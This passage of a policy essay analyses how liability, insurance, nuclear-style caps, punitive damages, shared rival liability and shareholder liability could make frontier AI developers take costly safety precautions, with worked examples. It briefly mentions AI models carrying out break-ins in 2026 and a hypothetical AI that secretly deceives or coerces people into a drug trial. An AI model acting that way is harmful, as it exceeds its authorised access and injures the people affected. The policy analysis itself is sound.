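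Fear of regulation seems a weaker explanation for the pauses in August, because Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety and President Trump opposed new restrictions. By late September, OpenAI was facing government investigations, so regulation could have had more influence on its later decisions. The threat of lawsuits had also grown. Moran describes a case in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

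Executives may also simply not want to hurt people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The company's legal structure also gives a lot of power to people other than ordinary shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters shareholders decide.

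These arrangements allow Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit but don't guarantee it. Zvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also infers from the filing that Anthropic won't slow development of its most advanced models on its own. After the share offering, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. If Zvi's reading and Amodei's promise are both accurate, the company would stop for a specific danger but would not let its rivals get far ahead just to reduce the general risk.

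The finances of Anthropic's founders could make them more or less willing to take extreme risks. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the company's IPO, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. Someone with $250 million outside the company has less to fear from its bankruptcy, but someone who plans to give away most of a fortune may care more than the average shareholder about harm to others.

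### Why the pauses and incidents don't settle the question

The pauses are consistent with the theory, which doesn't predict that a rich company will ignore every risk. OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, so its owners had a financial reason to prevent further break-ins, with or without limited liability. We don't know how much longer the company would have paused if its owners also had to bear the full cost of a catastrophe.

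For the same reason, the security incidents are poor evidence that the cap makes developers careless. If a developer expected to pay for all the damage from an incident, the cap can't have made it careless. It might have misjudged the danger or hurried to keep up with rivals. Even a very careful company can have accidents with a technology it doesn't fully understand.

Anthropic's history offers mixed evidence on whether a larger stake makes owners more careful. Its market value rose more than 25-fold between early 2025 and November 2026. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), but in August it paused some of its training. We can't attribute either decision to the size of the owners' stake, because Anthropic's models also became much more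 powerful over this period and competition intensified.

The Texas study could separate these causes because otherwise similar oil producers had to post bonds in different months. No court or legislature has yet created a similar difference among frontier AI developers.

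## Legal remedies and their record

Bankruptcy limits a developer's losses to what it owns. A law can weaken the effect of this limit by making someone with more money, such as an insurer, rival developers or the shareholders, share responsibility for a catastrophe. It can also charge the developer before anything goes wrong, while the developer can still pay. Governments have long required drivers, oil producers and nuclear operators to carry insurance or prove they can pay, and researchers have proposed similar rules for AI.

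### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

An insured developer pays for a possible catastrophe every year, whether or not it happens. Take the developer with a $100 billion stake, which refuses to spend $3 billion to cut the risk of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose the risk and the cost of the precaution are both annual, and an insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Full cover then costs $10 billion a year without the precaution and $2 billion with it, so the developer spends the $3 billion because it saves $8 billion in premiums.

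No insurer sells $1 trillion of cover, so the table also shows smaller policies. The owners' saving includes $0.8 billion for the lower risk of losing their own stake, except under full cover.

| Required cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Owners' expected saving | Worth $3bn to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $0.8bn | No |
| $2bn | $20m | $4m | $0.82bn | No |
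| $20bn | $200m | $40m | $0.96bn | No |
| $275bn | $2.75bn | $0.55bn | $3bn | Breaks even |
| $1tn | $10bn | $2bn | $8bn | Yes |

The premium alone would change this developer's decision only if the law required more than $275 billion of insurance. Trout estimated that the most any company can buy is about $20 billion. The law professor Gabriel Weil put the limit at around $10 billion in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

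In a later paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005), Shavell found that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe precautions, but can weaken the incentive to take them when insurers can't. For example, a developer with a $400 billion stake would pay for the $3 billion precaution without insurance. If the law made it buy full cover at a flat $10 billion a year, an accident would cost its owners nothing, and the developer would stop taking the precaution.

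Under a minimum asset rule, no one has to monitor developers' precautions. If only developers with at least $375 billion at stake could release the product, every developer that qualified would have a reason to be careful. But Shavell pointed out that such rules also exclude firms whose activities would benefit society. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a product that would earn $15 billion and would cost society $5 billion if the developer took the precaution. The developer should release the product, but the asset rule would forbid it. Under compulsory insurance, the developer could release it by paying $3 billion for the precaution and $2 billion for the premium.

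Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a high share price is enough to show that a developer can pay damages, or whether the developer must keep cash in a locked account. The locked account would protect victims better but cost the developer much more. Even a small requirement can help when the harm is common and cheap to prevent, as the Texas oil bonds did, but a bond that size would cover very little of a $1 trillion accident.

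Like an advance fee, an insurance premium corrects for a developer's optimism, because it depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure of a risk.

### Can insurers tell who is careful?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could judge individual AI developers. Their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws on the history of insurance against hacking. According to Trout's summary, cyber insurers have struggled to price the risk of a particular company's technology, so they rely on easily checked facts such as the company's size and industry.

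A premium based on size would be no lower for a developer that took the $3 billion precaution. Trout replies that such a premium would still make large deployments more expensive than small ones, which could slow a race to deploy. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a specific safeguard. Cyber insurers already do this to companies without multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity when they log in. This works when everyone agrees on the safeguard, but there may be no agreed list of safeguards for frontier AI.

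Cyber insurance has at least been profitable. Trout notes that the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 did not push insurers' payouts above their usual share of premiums. But he acknowledges that this is weak evidence of whether insurers charged each customer the right price, and that they kept their losses down partly by excluding or limiting catastrophic claims.

### The nuclear precedent

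The Price-Anderson Act has required US nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, and it caps what the industry owes after an accident. Congress passed it because utilities had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap helped encourage private investment.

The money comes in two layers:

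1. The owner of each large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. The American Nuclear Society notes that the requirement was $450 million until January 2024.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). They pay in annual installments after the accident, so they don't have to set the money aside.

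With 95 reactors, these figures add up to about $15.5 billion. The NRC gives a total of more than $16 billion, perhaps because it includes a 5% surcharge that the Act allows for legal costs. The total has grown since the Congressional Research Service (2018) described the scheme, when operators could owe up to $121.3 million for each of 102 reactors.

Suppose a nuclear accident did $10 billion of harm. Private insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners across the country would pay $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed would lose it, but would pay only about 1% of the damages for it, no more per reactor than any other owner.

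The other owners therefore have a strong reason to watch it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices. The institute once gave a utility's board and the NRC a set of warnings that the utility's managers had ignored. Trout reports that the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

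Private insurers also monitor nuclear plants through a pool they formed, American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports on the same plants.

The insurers also seem to have estimated the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study found that their premiums implied one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual incidents produced a figure closer to the insurers'. However, if an insurer charges extra for uncertainty, its premiums will imply more accidents than it actually expects.

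We can't tell how much of the industry's safety is due to insurance, because the NRC also regulates reactors strictly. The second layer is untested because no American accident has yet cost enough to trigger it.

### Is the nuclear cap a subsidy?

If an accident cost more than the two layers cover, victims would have no further claim on the industry, though state and local governments could ask Congress for more disaster relief. Suppose a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion. The public would bear about $84 billion of that loss, so the cap on liability would be worth roughly $840,000 a year per reactor. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the cap would be worth ten times as much.

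The cap is a subsidy compared with a world in which owners paid for all the harm they caused. But ordinary bankruptcy would also cap their losses. A company whose only valuable asset was the reactor that had just melted down could pay far less than $16 billion, so its victims are better off under the Act. A very rich owner could pay more than the cap, so the Act does reduce its liability.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes a similar bargain for AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for certain catastrophic events, so they could not pass the risk to customers with few assets. The law would require insurance and cap liability well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. He argues that insurance would be unaffordable without a cap, and that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably not make developers more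 careful.

The $3 billion precaution shows how that last argument could fail. If liability stopped at $200 billion and insurance covered all of it, the precaution would save the developer only $1.6 billion in premiums, less than it costs, so the developer would refuse it. Trout may be right if the most useful precautions are cheap.

Weil (2024) thinks the nuclear model is wrong for AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can let the public bear the remaining risk, but that nobody yet knows how to do this for very capable AI. Because AI lacks reliable safety rules, he wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

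### A narrow insurance mandate

In his later paper, Trout warns that a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve very little. If the law required about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, insurers would compete for the business and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and so would get no independent check on their judgment.

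He therefore proposes an insurance mandate that would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and cover only specified catastrophes. Each company would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that wasn't a captive (an insurer owned by the company it insures). Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

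Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the amount covered. He thinks the market would fail above about $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would threaten to make existing insurers pool the risk. Trout prefers a mutual because its members would share the benefits of safety research and could lend it their engineers.

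However, $2 billion of coverage is too little for the premium to have much effect. For the developer in the example, the $3 billion precaution would lower the premium by only $16 million a year. The insurer's losses would also stop at $2 billion, whether the accident did $2 billion of harm or $10 trillion, so it would have a reason to prevent catastrophes but no reason to limit the harm beyond $2 billion.

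The proposal therefore depends on inspections and conditions rather than prices. Because the law would forbid developers to operate uninsured, an insurer could force a developer to take the precaution by refusing to cover it otherwise. An expert insurer might do this well, but a mutual run by the developers might be reluctant to impose a condition that cost one of them $3 billion and saved the mutual $16 million.

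### A fee for government cover

A government can pay for larger disasters than any private insurer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of models above a certain size pay the government a fee for each training run, and that the government pay the claims if a catastrophe follows. Like the advance charges that Guerreiro and colleagues model, this fee could be large but still one that developers can afford.

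The government charged nuclear operators for a similar guarantee by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. Trout points out that this rewarded an operator for building a smaller plant but not for running it more safely. He wants AI fees to reflect the risk, which he would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if she expects most of the others to do the same. The government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, because the developer would want to understate its own risk.

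This method can reward experts for honesty but not for accuracy. If most of them shared the same mistake, it would pay them for reporting it, and catastrophes are so rare that there is no record of past outcomes to check against. Trout also recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This fee would have much the same weakness as the nuclear fees unless it also fell for developers that took precautions.

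He would spend some of the revenue on safety research that every developer could use. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the usual matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing from the government, but one that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The formula rewards research with wide benefits, but developers could abuse it by agreeing to support each other's projects.

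### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses. The developer could afford these damages, whereas it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and secretly deceives or coerces people into taking part. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that releasing the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm. The jury awards each injured participant $20 million on top of the $100,000, so the developer pays $2.01 billion in all.

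In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total harm the developer should have expected from injuries small enough to pay for. The last fraction compares E, a measure of how closely this victim's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, with the average E for all such injuries. If precautions that halved the risk of the injury would also halve the risk of a catastrophe, E is 1. If they would cut the risk of a catastrophe by only 10%, E is 0.2. Without this fraction, a developer could escape punitive damages by preventing only the small failures that lead to lawsuits.

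A jury would have to estimate CT carefully. Suppose the failure in the drug trial had only a 10% chance of happening, and no other near miss was likely. The expected harm to participants was then $1 million, not $10 million, so under the formula each would receive $200 million, which raises the total to $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion costs the developer $2 billion on average, which matches the risk it created. But Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did. The total would then be $2 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $200 million.

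The correct award therefore grows as near misses become rarer. The developer in the earlier example creates $10 billion of expected harm. If it has a 10% chance of a near miss, the award has to be $100 billion, which is everything its owners have at stake. If the chance is any lower, the developer can't pay the full award, so punitive damages also lose some of their deterrent effect.

This remedy fails completely if a catastrophe comes without warning. Weil (2024) accepts this in *The limits of liability*, but sees no strong reason to think such catastrophes are likely. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 show that some dangerous behavior does first cause harm small enough for a developer to pay for, but they don't show that the worst dangers would appear this way.

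American law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and Weil's example uses a ratio of 200 to 1. Legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but they couldn't remove the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

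In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout also objects that juries' estimates would vary widely and that developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on precautions. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it could study an actual failure. This is a good reply to the concern that the estimates would be poor, but it is weaker on whether developers could predict them.

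The awards would also be a windfall for a few victims. The abstract of the full proposal, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund. The developer would pay the same amount, so its incentive would not change.

### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one frontier developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. He borrows the idea from the state associations through which insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

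Suppose a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, and four rivals share the unpaid $900 billion equally. The developer's owners still lose only $100 billion, so on their own they would refuse the $3 billion precaution. But it would reduce the rivals' combined expected bill by 0.8% of $900 billion, or $7.2 billion. The rivals could pay for the precaution themselves and still be $4.2 billion better off.

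The rivals would have to cooperate, since each would gain only $1.8 billion from a precaution that costs $3 billion. They would also need to know what the developer was doing, and AI companies keep much of their work secret. Friedman expects the shared liability to encourage agreements on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests exempting these from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

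One objection is moral hazard: a developer might take more risks if its rivals paid for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after the developer had used up its own money. Its owners would lose as much as they do now, so they would have no new reason to be careless. The remaining cost would shift from the victims to companies better able to prevent the harm.

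However, he also considers making the rivals pay sooner, in case the failing company was close to an important safety discovery. If they paid everything above $20 billion, the owners' expected loss from a 1% risk would fall from $1 billion to $0.2 billion. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay, which would restore some of the owners' incentive to avoid the risk.

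The scheme would also have much less money behind it than the number of companies suggests, because a catastrophe that frightened customers away from AI would reduce the value of every developer at once. Even in good times, only a handful of frontier AI companies could share a loss, whereas the nuclear industry can spread one over 95 reactors.

Friedman's formula for the shares may not reward care either. A developer could lower its share by using less computing power, but extra testing would lower it only if the formula measured testing.

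### Making shareholders pay

The most direct remedy is to remove limited liability for claims by accident victims. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman made the best-known case for this in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Under their proposal, if a company couldn't pay its accident victims, each shareholder would owe a part of the shortfall proportional to her holding. Shareholders would still owe nothing to the company's banks and suppliers.

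In the $1 trillion accident, the shortfall is $900 billion. Someone with $1,000 of shares would lose them and owe another $9,000, and a founder with 1% of the company would owe $9 billion. If all the shareholders could pay, they would together bear the whole $1 trillion, so taking the $3 billion precaution would save them $8 billion on average as a group.

If each shareholder owed a part of the debt in proportion to their holding, shares would stay easy to trade, since buyers would never have to pay another shareholder's part. But collecting the money would be hard, because victims might have to pursue millions of people, many of them abroad. Joseph Grundfest, a securities lawyer, argued in 1992 that investors would find ways around the rule, for instance by leaving ownership of the shares to people or companies that victims couldn't easily sue. If he is right, the shares would end up with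 owners who are themselves judgment-proof. The rule would also discourage small investors from funding new companies.

A harsher idea that circulated online in 2026 was for a legislature to declare a company an "unlimited liability corporation" after it caused a catastrophe, so that victims could take the personal property of its executives and perhaps its shareholders. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, so such a declaration would probably be invalid. A general rule passed in advance would avoid that problem and deter executives more effectively, because they would know about it when they decided whether to take the risk.

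### Liability or regulation?

A regulator can require a precaution without making anyone pay for a catastrophe. In the example, the $3 billion precaution saves the owners $0.8 billion in expected losses, so its net cost to them is $2.2 billion. A fine of more than $2.2 billion would therefore be enough to deter them from skipping it if they were certain to be fined. If the regulator caught only half of those who skipped it, the fine would have to be more than $4.4 billion. The developer could easily pay either amount.

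A firm can't pay damages beyond its assets, and this truncation of liability is a strong reason to prefer regulation for the largest harms. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) conclude, partly because of truncation, that if the United States had to choose between regulation and lawsuits, it should probably choose regulation. Court cases can also take years, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused their injury. A developer might even avoid investigating a danger because the records could be used against it in a lawsuit.

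One argument for keeping liability alongside regulation is that regulators can fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence. Courts usually treat obeying the rules as evidence of care rather than proof of it, so the threat of lawsuits can encourage companies to do more than the rules require.

Weil would rely first on liability, because a regulator can require the $3 billion precaution only if it knows that the precaution exists, and he thinks developers are much more likely to discover such precautions. Strict liability would give them a reason to look, and to delay a release until they had better safety tools. His argument is strongest for harms that developers can pay for, since for larger ones it depends on punitive damages and shares all their difficulties.

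Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out a drawback of strict liability. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover, so if the company's insurer must also pay for the same injuries, customers pay for two sets of insurance, partly through higher prices. They could be worse off overall unless strict liability made products much safer. This concern is serious for everyday injuries but seems less relevant to a catastrophe, where victims may never have bought the product and their own insurance may not cover the loss.

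A directive the European Union adopted in 2024 applies strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, and gave member states until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It should help victims win their cases, but it doesn't require developers to insure themselves against the claims.

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability instead. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies authorized by the government. Developers that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by people who misused their models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing private bodies could try different approaches.

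This protection would weaken deterrence relatively little for a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the threat of lawsuits is already too weak. It would matter more for harms that developers can afford to pay for. If misuse had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, the developer would currently expect to pay up to $0.5 billion, but with the protection it would expect to pay nothing. The public would then depend on the private bodies' standards. These bodies would compete for developers' business and might lower their standards to win it, although Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

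Van der Merwe and colleagues are cautious about such exchanges. They warn that a company with guaranteed protection has less reason to exceed the required standard, which could keep safety practices from improving while people still know little about making AI safe. They think unconditional protection, like that which US law gives websites for their users' posts, would be a mistake.

Strict rules of any kind could drive developers to other countries. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. He also notes that the threat of damages has little effect on officials, so liability would become less useful if governments took over AI development.

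### When nobody is left to pay

A remedy that collects money only after the harm cannot deter a developer from causing human extinction, because no victims would be left to bring a claim, no court to hear it and no insurer to pay it. Trout observes that governments are judgment-proof against this risk too, so a government guarantee would not help. Only a charge or rule that takes effect beforehand could deter the developer.

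Even the expected cost may be more than a developer can pay. In the interview with Filan, Weil discusses a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, not counting people who might have lived later. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected cost of $80 billion, which would take most of a $100 billion developer's value.

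If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the fee would be $800 billion. The developer couldn't pay it, so a law that required payment before training would amount to a ban. Whether training went ahead would depend almost entirely on the estimate of the risk. A developer that believed the chance was one in 10 million would expect to owe only $8 billion, and there are no past cases to test either estimate against.
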